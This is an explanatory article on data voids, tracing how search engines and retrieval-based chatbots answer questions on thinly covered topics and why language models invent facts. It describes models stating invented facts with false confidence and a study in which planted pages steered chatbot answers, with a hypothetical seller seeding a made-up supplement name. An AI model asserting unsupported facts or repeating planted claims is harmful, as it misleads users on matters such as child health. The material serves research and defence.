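# Data voids and what language models say when reliable sources are scarce

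## How search engines and language models answer a question

A data void is a question or topic on which reliable information is absent, scarce or outnumbered by poor material. Researchers first described data voids in web search, where a search for an unusual phrase may return only pages by whoever chose to write about it. Data voids now also matter for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply in prose instead of returning a list of links.

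Many people ask these programs questions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Health is a common subject. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason and 22% use them for information about treatments.

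Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, imagine one such question. A parent asks a chatbot whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The name is an invention. In the story a disinformer, someone who spreads false information on purpose, picked it because nothing about it existed online, and then put up pages to sell the product. The disinformer also visits a parents' forum, claims that nothing except Ulvexa helped their child, and urges others to look it up for themselves. So the parent arrives with a search term that the seller supplied, and believes that the investigation is their own. (Anyone who searches for the name today may find the paper, which calls the product a hoax. Suppose that the parent asks before it came out.)

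### The search engine

A search engine answers a query by searching an index, a database of pages it gathered beforehand, rather than the live web. In its guide for website owners, Google divides the work into three stages (crawling, indexing and serving results) and warns that some pages drop out at each stage.

The web has no central register, so search engines find pages with automated programs called crawlers, which follow links from known pages to new ones. Site owners can also submit lists of their own pages. Some pages are not crawled because the owner forbids it or because visitors have to log in. During indexing, the engine analyses the text, titles and images of the pages it has fetched. It groups pages with similar content, chooses one to represent the group, and records details such as the language and the country the content is meant for. Google does not promise to index every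 page it processes, and it lists low quality among its reasons for leaving a page out.

In the serving stage, which users see, the engine finds the indexed pages that match the query and ranks them. Google says relevance depends on hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Google's *Helping people and businesses learn how Search works* describes ranking systems that sort hundreds of billions of pages by factors such as meaning, quality and usability.

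Search engines rank pages against each other, so in a data void the top result may be very bad. The seller cannot pay Google for a higher ranking. On a subject like vitamin D, the seller's page would have to outrank hospitals, health agencies and decades of accumulated articles, but on "Ulvexa" it has no competition. The seller's main difficulty comes before ranking, in getting the page crawled and indexed.

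Before the seller publishes anything, a parent who searches for the name would probably find products with similar names and general advice on children and supplements. Afterwards the seller's page comes first, perhaps followed by the forum thread, and then the same loosely related results. Nothing in this list identifies Ulvexa as a hoax, but the parent could notice that the web address is unfamiliar, that no pharmacy or health agency appears, and that the results after the second are off the subject. Guerra and colleagues argue that an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable source among them, is itself a warning, and that a written answer hides it. A parent in a hurry may also miss the warning by clicking on the first link.

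### The language model on its own

A language model can answer with no search at all, from its training alone. Researchers call this a closed-book answer.

The first stage of training, pretraining, is one exercise repeated over an enormous amount of text: predict the next word. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a word or a piece of one.) Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure compares this forecast with the word that really came next, and adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the real word would have received a higher probability. To write an answer, the model runs the exercise forward. It selects a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole answer of *n* words is the product of the single steps, each conditional on the words before it:

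P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

No term in this product measures whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar point about the training text, which contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Even so, the likely continuation is usually also the true one on well-covered subjects, such as the capital of France, on which thousands of texts agree.

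Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers. This turns a program that continues text into one that replies to questions. At this stage, developers can also teach the model to admit ignorance or decline certain requests.

If the parent asks a closed-book model about Ulvexa before the seller's page exists, the model's training text will contain nothing about the product. But it will contain a vast number of paragraphs about other supplements, and the name sounds like a brand, so the model may answer, "Ulvexa is a herbal supplement, generally considered safe for children over four at half the adult dose." Each part of that answer resembles common statements about supplements, but none of it has a source. The same model might instead reply that it has no information about a product of this name and suggest asking a pharmacist. Which reply it gives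 depends heavily on whether its training rewarded guessing.

The seller's new page does not affect a closed-book answer if the model's training text predates the page. If a later model is trained on text that includes it, the seller's claims can appear in that model's answers without a search or a link to their source.

### The language model with a search engine

Many chatbots can now fetch documents, usually through a web search, and write their answers from them. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or sometimes grounding. Search engines have adopted it too, so a single results page now often contains both a written answer and a list of links.

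The first step is the query. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and a question about a name that hardly occurs in the training text is likely to trigger a search. The system rarely passes on the user's own words. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a short query on CCR8 drug development, review the results, and then send a narrower query on one drug and a conference. Google's guide to the AI features of its search engine describes a related method called query fan-out, in which the model issues several related queries at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds can turn into separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention.

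For Ulvexa, the queries might cover ingredients, side effects and use in children. Every query that contains the name leads to the same seller's page, so three searches find no more than one would, whereas on an ordinary subject they would broaden the evidence. A query without the name may find sound general advice about supplements for children. That advice is useful but doesn't cover this product, and a reputable link beside the seller's can make the whole answer look better supported than it is.

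AI search tools get their results from much the same systems as ordinary search. Google's AI features use its ordinary index and ranking systems, and a page must be in the index before it can appear in them. ChatGPT sometimes relies on outside search providers; OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing. Pages missing from an index are therefore also missing from the results a chatbot gets from it. Searching lets a chatbot find newer and more obscure pages than its training text included, but it can't find a reliable page if nobody has written one.

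The system then selects which pages to use. It may retrieve many and build its answer on a few, and users usually see only the result. In the synthesis step, the retrieved text goes into the model's input together with the question. The model predicts words exactly as it did before, but its predictions now depend heavily on that text. This is a great improvement on the model's memory if the text includes a good page, but if the only page is the seller's, the model is likely to repeat the seller's claims. Developers can train models to weigh their sources, and search engines try to filter out spam, but next-word prediction does not itself check whether a page is honest.

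The last step is citation, which attaches links to the answer. Guerra and colleagues distinguish four outcomes for a page. It is *cited* if the answer contains both its content and a link to it, *used* if the content appears without a link, *listed* if the link appears without the content, and *absent* if neither appears. The *used* case is the hardest on readers, who have no way to trace the claim. At best, a citation shows that a claim appears on some page. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open the source and check.

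Suppose the seller's page is in the index and recommends Ulvexa from the age of three. A searching model may tell the parent that Ulvexa is a plant-based supplement suitable for children from three, add a line about consulting a doctor, and attach a link. Working from the same page, it may instead say that the only page on the product comes from its seller, so there is no independent evidence that it is safe, which is a much better answer. With the first answer, the parent doesn't see the loosely related results that showed, in the list of links, how little there was about Ulvexa. The selection step removed them as irrelevant, which is normally what a reader wants.

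### Five outcomes

When sources are thin, an answer can turn out in five ways. The sample answers here are made up, like the product.

| Outcome | What the parent might read | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Ulvexa is an invented name, and no such supplement exists. | Reliable information reached the model, or it guessed well | None needed, unless it was a guess |
| Abstention | There is no reliable information on Ulvexa, so its safety is unknown. | The evidence is missing, or the search missed it | Better sources, or a better search |
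| Refusal | This service does not give advice on supplements for children. | A rule or policy | A change of rule |
| Confabulation | Ulvexa is safe from the age of four at half the adult dose. | The model filled a gap with likely words | Training and tests that do not reward guessing; documents to work from |
| Repeating a poor source | Ulvexa is suitable from the age of three. | A false page in the search results or the training text | Better sources, and more scrutiny of the ones found |

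Much of the research uses a coarser scheme. OpenAI sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. This is enough for scoring a quiz, but it groups confabulation with the repetition of a poor source, and the two need different and partly opposed remedies. Giving a model a search engine is a sensible remedy for confabulation, but in a data void it can replace an invented answer with the seller's answer. Training a model to stick closely to its documents has the same drawback, because even a model that does this perfectly will repeat the seller's claims.

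The parent cannot tell these two errors apart from the answer alone; someone has to search for a source. If the age of three appears on the seller's site, the model repeated it. If no page mentions half the adult dose, the model made it up.

Abstention and refusal are also easy to confuse, since both leave the parent without an answer. An abstention means that a search or the training text provided no evidence to go on, whereas a refusal does not indicate whether evidence exists. A chatbot with a rule against advice on children's supplements would also decline a question about vitamin D, where evidence is plentiful. A parent who mistakes a refusal for an abstention may conclude that nobody knows the answer, while one who mistakes an abstention for a refusal may suspect that someone is hiding it. More research on supplements would not end a refusal, and a looser rule would not produce missing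 evidence.

"No such supplement exists" is a correct answer about Ulvexa only because the name is invented. A model that found no pages about a real product from a small local firm could give the same answer, and it would be false. An empty search supports only the weaker statement that no reliable information was found, which is an abstention.

The five labels fit single statements better than whole answers, because real answers often mix them. A chatbot might repeat the seller's minimum age, link to the page, and then add a dose that isn't on it. The age is a repeated claim and the dose is a confabulation, though both have the same citation.

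## What counts as a data void

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, coined the term "data void". He developed the idea with danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher who founded the institute Data & Society. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that in 2016 the two of them watched conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups take over search terms that few people used. These groups surrounded a term with many pages and posts, rather than only promoting one website, so that a curious searcher would keep running into the same story. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), the first report on the subject, appeared in May 2018, and a second report with the same title followed in 2019. Microsoft's summary of Golebiewski and boyd also dates the name to May 2018. According to boyd, Google preferred "information gap" because a Microsoft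 employee had invented "data void".

Golebiewski and boyd apply the term "data void" to searches for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". They picture a long tail of queries, from "basketball", which has almost endless results, to a random string of letters. Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, lies in between. In early 2018, a search for its name returned mostly pages that weather, property and directory services generate for every town in the United States. Nobody was misusing the name, but anyone with a website and a little skill at search ranking could have reached the first page of results. Few users look further. On Bing, less than 3% of queries led someone to the next page.

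Most data voids do no harm because hardly anyone searches for those terms. According to APO's *Data voids*, a summary of the 2019 report, they become dangerous when a news event or an unfamiliar phrase in a story leads many people to search for the same term. Search engines made this worse by always trying to return something; boyd recalls that, in the years when the idea took shape, they never told users there was too little information.

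### Five types

The 2019 report sorts voids into five types, of which breaking news is the simplest. On 5 November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. In *The Fragmentation of Truth*, boyd (2019) could find no searches for the town in the previous two years. The first people to look it up found property listings and census data. Google then turned to Twitter and Reddit for fresher material, where far-right groups were spreading the claim that the gunman belonged to Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement. A Newsweek journalist wrote a careful article about this campaign, but its headline attributed the claim to far-right media only in the last few words, which Google cut off to fit its results page. For the first 72 hours, the shortened headline appeared above the other results and seemed to confirm the rumour.

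News organisations eventually fill this kind of void, but often after most people have stopped searching. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared when people searched with when corrections appeared. The Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or days after searches had died down, although a San Antonio newspaper and a few blogs were quicker.

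With strategic new terms, people publish pages using a term before many others search for it. "Crisis actor" once meant a person who plays a victim in emergency training. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school, conspiracy theorists used it to claim that the people grieving on television were performers, and they made many videos about this. The phrase stayed obscure until 2018, when a CNN presenter asked David Hogg, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, about the accusation. Viewers then searched for the term and found the videos already on YouTube.

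The best-known case involves the phrase "black on white crime". Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshippers in Charleston in 2015, wrote in his manifesto that he had typed it into Google and had never been the same since. The first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. According to Golebiewski and boyd, only people in white supremacist circles made websites that used the phrase. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase and the search results became more varied, so white nationalists switched to "white victims of crimes by blacks".

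Data voids can also form around outdated terms, when writers abandon a term before searchers do. Because search engines favour fresh pages, whoever still writes about the term can take over its search results. The usual example is "social justice". *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation* (boyd, 2019) describes a student who hears the phrase in class, types it into YouTube and gets a video by PragerU, a conservative organisation, which presents social justice as something invented to suppress the viewer. The example is a little odd, since the phrase was hardly obsolete in 2019, but YouTube lacked videos that explained it. An earlier example of boyd's is a better example of an outdated term. A Google search for "Negro" brought up notices that the word is outdated and offensive, whereas YouTube returned archive clips without context, with racist comments underneath.

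The fourth type, fragmented concepts, arises when people use two sets of terms for the same subject. Guerra and colleagues recount that during a scandal in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" led to separate clusters of pages with different political slants. The fifth type, problematic queries, includes questions such as "Did the Holocaust happen?" Historians have documented the Holocaust in detail, but few people had made videos answering that question. In early 2019, the first YouTube result for it was a video by a Holocaust denier.

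The types overlap. The 2018 report had only three, and it filed "black on white crime" under problematic search terms, while EC and colleagues and Guerra and colleagues both put it under strategic new terms. Still, the examples reveal something that a definition by topic misses. On the Holocaust, and on the Vatican scandal, good information existed and a different query would have found it. In such cases the void belongs to one wording on one search system. A chatbot that rewrites the question before it searches might well escape this kind of void. It has no such way out with "Ulvexa", where every wording leads to the seller. (Guerra and colleagues adapted all five types to chatbots, and their planted pages turned up in 31% of answers.)

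### Gaps that are not voids

A question with no known answer is not a data void if reliable sources explain that the answer is unknown. Nobody knows whether there is life on other planets, but astronomers have written a great deal about why, so a reader can easily find out where the matter stands. The first hours after the Sutherland Springs shooting were a data void because the public did not know the gunman's motive and hardly any reliable source had yet written that it was unknown.

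Disagreement among good sources is also different from a data void. Economists have studied for decades whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and a search returns many competent studies with conflicting results. The right answer describes the dispute. Answering well is harder when somebody has manufactured the dispute. On YouTube, boyd observed, health organisations had posted sound videos on vaccines, and opponents of vaccination commented on them, linked to them and watched them together with their own, until the site's recommendations led from one to the other. Reliable information was plentiful in that case, but a chatbot that treated the two sets of videos as two sides of an expert debate would misjudge their quality.

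Whether a topic is a data void depends on what people have published about it, not on whether the thing exists. Unicorns don't exist, but they aren't a data void, because encyclopedias explain that they aren't real. Ulvexa, a product that doesn't exist, stopped being a complete void once the paper about it came out.

Withheld information is the hardest gap to tell from a true void. Scholars of ignorance, boyd writes, distinguish what nobody knows yet, what people have forgotten or lost, and what somebody has deliberately polluted. She adds a fourth kind that matters for search engines, which is knowledge that is not public in a form machines can read. Examples would be an unpublished drug trial or a court file that exists only on paper. For someone using a search engine, these are effectively voids, but releasing or scanning the document would fill them, whereas a true void requires somebody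 to do the research first. Censorship or a lack of pages in the reader's language can also create a void for only some readers.

### Hard cases

Suppose a search returns nine bad pages and one good one. As boyd explains Golebiewski's term, a data void means that no high-quality information is available, so this search would not qualify. It does qualify under the definition used here, which requires only that poor material outnumber the good. EC and colleagues take a middle position and consider a void filled once authoritative media appear among the top results and Wikipedia has the relevant information.

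For a person reading a list of search results, the good page's rank matters a lot. *Data Void Exploits* (Mannino, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) measures this by scoring each page as one divided by its rank, so the second result scores ½, and adding up the scores for each side. If the only good page among ten comes first, it scores 1 against about 1.9 for the nine bad pages together. If it comes tenth, it scores 0.1 against 2.8. The same ten pages can therefore be a tolerable set of results or close to a void, depending on their order. For a chatbot, this score matters less than which pages the system selects, and a good page in tenth place may be enough if the system picks it.

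Voids also change over time. Mannino and colleagues applied their score to searches for "Nellie Ohr", a name that conspiracy theorists seized on in 2017 to discredit the investigation into links between Donald Trump's campaign and Russia. They reconstructed what a searcher would have found on past dates and had ChatGPT sort the pages into disinformation, rebuttal and irrelevant material. At first only one side appeared in the results. Then rebuttals appeared, and the lead switched between the two sides until the results settled after about two years. There was a void at the beginning, but the term fits the whole two years less well, since good and bad pages were competing for most of that time. EC and colleagues similarly doubt that breaking news is a void, describing it as a mixture of good information and garbage more than a complete absence of information.

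Whether a term is a data void depends on the question being asked. The automatically generated pages about Harrold-Oklaunion are presumably accurate, so someone who wants the weather there will find it, but someone who wants to know about a local dispute will probably find nothing.

One of the three types in the 2018 report, voids that passively reflect social bias, seems to fall outside the definition. Golebiewski and boyd's example is an image search for "CEO" that returned page after page of white men. But pictures of chief executives are plentiful, though one-sided. The later list of five types does not include this one.

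The remedy for a data void depends on its cause. Golebiewski and boyd argue that a search engine cannot solve the problem by removing bad pages, because new ones will replace them as long as there is nothing better to show. If good pages exist but are hard to find because of wording or ranking, a search engine can help a good deal without anyone writing a new page.

### Google's warning banners

Google eventually added banners to warn users about weak search results. It introduced one in 2020 for searches with no close matches, another in 2021 for results that were changing quickly, and a third in 2022 for results of doubtful quality, which began, "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search". The company gave few details of when these banners would appear. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for the banners in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*.

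They wanted queries that might lead into data voids, but did not want to choose the topics themselves. So they collected about 5 million social media posts that linked to search engines. Many of these posts in effect invited readers to look something up. They extracted 1.4 million different queries, ran all of them through Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and saved the first page of results each time.

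Google showed a banner for about 1% of the queries. Nearly all of these were the milder warning about poor matches, which appeared mostly on long queries. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries in the first wave, or 0.021%, and for 0.015% in the second. It also appeared inconsistently. When the researchers repeated the 301 queries every few hours for over two weeks in June 2024, 40 drew the banner every time, 166 never did, and 90 drew it only some of the time. *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* (Williams, 2025) shows two result pages for "vril lizard", a mythical creature that supposedly controls politicians' minds. Google produced both pages within hours of each other, and only one had the warning.

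The low-quality warning banner also never appeared for queries that used "site:" and a web address to restrict the results to one website. One query in the collection restricted a search for "covid vaccine detox" to naturalnews.com, a site with the lowest possible quality score. Anyone who clicked on the link to that search saw Google results from that site alone. The void was artificial, since other websites had plenty of good information about the vaccines.

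To estimate how many voids Google had left unmarked, Robertson and colleagues tried two other definitions. Under the first, a page of results is a void if its websites have an average quality score of 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. By this definition, 0.83%, 0.72% and 0.63% of queries in the three waves led to voids. For the second, they trained a neural network to predict Google's banners from the query, the names of the websites and the titles of their pages. They counted a page of results as a void if the network predicted a banner with at least 90% confidence, which it did for 1.16%, 0.44% and 0.72% of queries. The network found about 58 times as many voids as Google had marked in the first wave, and about 29 times as many in the second.

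Those multiples support the conclusion that Google warned rarely, but they are weaker evidence of how many voids there were. Although the two alternative definitions give similar totals, Google's banner and the website scores hardly agree on individual cases. Only 17.9% of the result pages that carried the banner in the first wave fell below the 0.5 cut-off. The network did not reproduce Google's choices closely either. Of the 74 queries that gained a banner between the first and second waves, 15 were among its 1,000 most confident predictions. That is far better than chance in a set of 1.4 million, and perfect prediction was impossible because the banner came and went within hours. But this result doesn't show how many of the extra voids a careful reader would recognise. Two people who checked each model's top 20 predictions agreed well with each other and rated this network's the most accurate,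 but their check covers only the top of the list.

The researchers also extrapolate to 38.5 million voids a day across Google. This figure deserves little weight because it assumes that people type the same mix of queries that others post as links on social media. The researchers think their rates are probably a lower bound, partly because few of the queries concerned conspiracies. But some people post search links because they want others to see bad pages, which would push the measured rate up.

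The low-quality banner disappeared in August 2024, and none of the 1.4 million queries in the September wave triggered it. Average website quality had barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.792, and many of the queries that used to get a warning still led to poor sites, so better results would not have justified removing it. Google did not announce the change, according to Williams, and the reason remains unknown.

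### Shortages during the vaccine rollout

Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026), in *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media and Web Searches*, start from demand and supply instead of from a page of results. They studied five COVID-19 vaccines in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom from January 2020 to April 2021. Supply is the number of Facebook posts, tweets or online news articles that mention a vaccine. For demand they use views of Wikipedia pages and, as a check, Google search trends. They divide each series by its own average over the whole period and subtract:

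δₜ = (supply on day t ÷ average supply) − (demand on day t ÷ average demand)

If posts about a vaccine are at three times their usual level while page views are at eight times theirs, δ is 3 − 8 = −5. Demand always fluctuates, so the researchers remove the long-term trend and regular cycles, then flag only the days when the remainder is unusually far from its normal range. A flagged day is a void if δ is negative and an overabundance if δ is positive.

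The researchers tested the method on artificial data with planted spikes. It raised almost no false alarms once the spikes were large, but its combined accuracy score levelled off at about 0.69 out of 1, which implies that it missed nearly half of even the biggest spikes. It therefore probably undercounts real voids. In the real data, it identified between 2% and 8% of daily observations as voids, depending on the country and the source. These voids clustered around the start of vaccination, and the longest lasted 29 days, including one for Moderna on Facebook in Italy.

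The researchers then checked the quality of the links people posted, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. The table gives shares of the posts that linked to a rated site, from December 2020 onwards.

| Platform | Kind of day | Links to sites with a full score of 100 | Links to sites scoring below 40 |
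|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Normal | 33.7% | 5.5% |
| Facebook | Void | 20.8% | 6.1% |
| Facebook | Overabundance | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| Twitter | Normal | 31.6% | 22.5% |
| Twitter | Void | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Twitter | Overabundance | 31.1% | 15.7% |

On both platforms, the highest-scoring sources' share fell during voids and the lowest-scoring sources' share rose. On Facebook the rise was slight, and most of the lost share went to sites with middle scores, from 60 to 99. On Twitter the lowest-scoring sites gained nearly five percentage points. Scalco and colleagues describe this as an association and do not claim that voids cause misinformation. A safety scare, for example, could both send people to Wikipedia and increase the number of links to unreliable sites.

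These periods may also not be data voids in Golebiewski and boyd's sense. Supply includes every post, true or false, so a surge of rumours would make a void less likely to register. Demand includes people who opened a Wikipedia article and so had already found a source of some kind. Because each series is measured against its own average, a subject with too little good material all year looks balanced every day. The method therefore suits sudden shortages, such as those during breaking news, but would miss the Holocaust query.

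Both studies rely on other people's judgement of what is reliable. Robertson and colleagues use Google's banners and a set of scores for 11,519 websites, and Scalco and colleagues depend on NewsGuard to assess quality. Such ratings apply to whole sites, so they miss a false article in a good newspaper or a sound one on a bad site. People who distrust the raters will also dispute what counts as a data void, especially in politics. For obscure subjects, often nobody has rated the sites at all. In the first wave of the Google study, more than a third of the result pages contained no website with a usable score. A new site selling Ulvexa would have been unrated, so an average of quality scores could not have identified it.

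## Why language models invent answers

A closed-book model with no training data on the name Ulvexa could respond that it doesn't recognize it, but often it makes something up. This doesn't happen only with invented products. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none expressed uncertainty.

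"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains invented answers in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that makes up certain kinds of facts, even if its training text contains no errors. Later training doesn't fix this, because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which matters a little because the second step puts much of the blame on tests that other people wrote.

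### Facts without a pattern

A model can learn some things as rules. After enough English text, it can spell correctly in sentences that nobody has written before. But a birthday follows no rule and can't be inferred from anything else about a person, so a model that hasn't read the date has 365 to choose from. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI reports asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

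How often a model will make up such facts depends on how many of them its training text left out. We can estimate this from the training text itself, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing called the Good-Turing estimate. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Kalai and colleagues call this share, here 20%, the singleton rate. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. A fresh statement from the same source should have about the same chance of being about someone whose birthday the text doesn't give.

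The number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data, 200 in this case, indicates how many similar birthdays the model never read. The model has read those 200 and may remember some of them, so the singleton rate is not a list of the facts it will get wrong. Closed-book questions about data voids are mostly about facts the model never read.

The next premise is that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated language model assigns each kind of statement a probability close to its frequency in real text. If 20% of real birthday statements concern people who are missing from the training text, about 20% of the model's birthday statements will too. For each of these people, the model has 365 equally plausible dates to choose from, so it is right once in 365 times. Just under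 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false.

For arbitrary facts like these, the theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. The third term shrinks slowly. With a million examples it is still about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least about 8% for a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to about 19%. The theorem also shows that some calibrated method errs hardly more often than *s*, so the lower bound can't be much higher than *s*.

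An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), helps explain why good prediction leads to false statements. The paper uses the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. The web is full of posts like this, each published once, so a model that predicts text well has to treat them as likely. This is useful for a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But when the same model writes such a post from scratch, it will almost certainly describe a lunch that never happened.

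Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to solve the problem, according to the newer theorem, which allows for such examples. People write "I don't know" when they lack an answer themselves, regardless of whether a particular model has read the answer. A model that imitates them will learn how often people abstain, and on which topics, but not when it should abstain itself.

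The theorem relies on several idealised assumptions:

- The training examples are independent samples from a source that does not change, and they contain no errors.
- Users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains.
- Each fact can be written in only one way.
- The right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.

The first three make the model's task easier than it is in reality, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The fourth makes the task harder than it is in reality, because many obscure facts are partly predictable. Someone's first name is a clue to the decade of their birth, and a supplement's name may be a clue to its ingredients. The 20% is an illustration, and the paper doesn't report a singleton rate for any real training text, so the theorem explains why models invent facts but doesn't predict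 how often ChatGPT will do it.

Missing facts are only one cause of errors. The paper's most general theorem compares writing with the easier task of sorting an equal mixture of true statements and random errors. Any language model can do this by labeling a statement valid if it gives the statement a higher probability than each error would get if probability were spread evenly over all possible errors. The share of errors in what the model writes is then at least twice the share of the mixture it sorts wrongly, minus small corrections. If the model sorts no better than a coin toss, it gets half of the mixture wrong, and almost everything it writes on that subject will be false.

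Some errors are not caused by missing knowledge. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, according to OpenAI. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Testing the bound on small models

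Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory with models small enough to train thousands of them. The simplest models predicted each item only from the one before it. The researchers trained these on facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from almost nothing to about 50%. That is well below the singleton rate, but miscalibration also rose, and the theory's lower bound on false statements subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

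They then trained four small modern models on made-up biographies and tried to reduce the errors by worsening the models' calibration. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. T5-Small, the smallest model, made false statements at a rate roughly 40% lower, and its answers to direct questions stayed about as accurate. The model had become overconfident about a few biographies, so it wrote more about those and less about people it had barely learned about.

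This supports the direction of the theory but not its exact numbers, which Miao and Kearns found to vary a lot between models. The remedy's effect also depends on timing. In the two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced the errors by 8–10%, while late repetition made them more frequent. The initials and employers listed in the paper suggest that its reviewers were the two people whose theorem it tests.

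Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to make up references. Yet these are among the best-known confabulations, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 over invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store every title along with everything else. If so, a model may fail to recall a fact even when it appears several times in the training text.

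### The reward for guessing

The singleton bound has little relevance to the chatbots that people use. The further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot usually makes it less well calibrated, and if the miscalibration δ is large enough, the bound no longer guarantees any errors. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and much less so afterwards. Chatbots still invent answers, so there must be another explanation.

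Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. Most tests of these models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore gives a higher average score than saying "I don't know", however small the chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Choose a confidence threshold *t* and let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect, if it answers,

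*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. (Multiply by 1 − *t* and the expression becomes *p* − *t*.) With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Now take a model that is 40% sure of a date. Under plain accuracy it can expect 0.4 points from answering and none from abstaining, so it should answer. Under the penalty it can expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so it should abstain. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

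Two OpenAI models show how much the choice of rule matters. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a certain politician was vice-president. The last three columns of the table, calculated from the first three, give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
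| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions said that only right answers counted and told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy without those instructions had come from declining to answer. With any of these penalties for wrong answers, however, both models would have scored higher by never answering.

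Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests to find out how common the no-penalty rule is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to rate replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions can place an honest but unhelpful reply below a "fair" one that contains invented facts. Some less prominent tests reward abstention. In one question from a bias test, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the correct answer to who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell.

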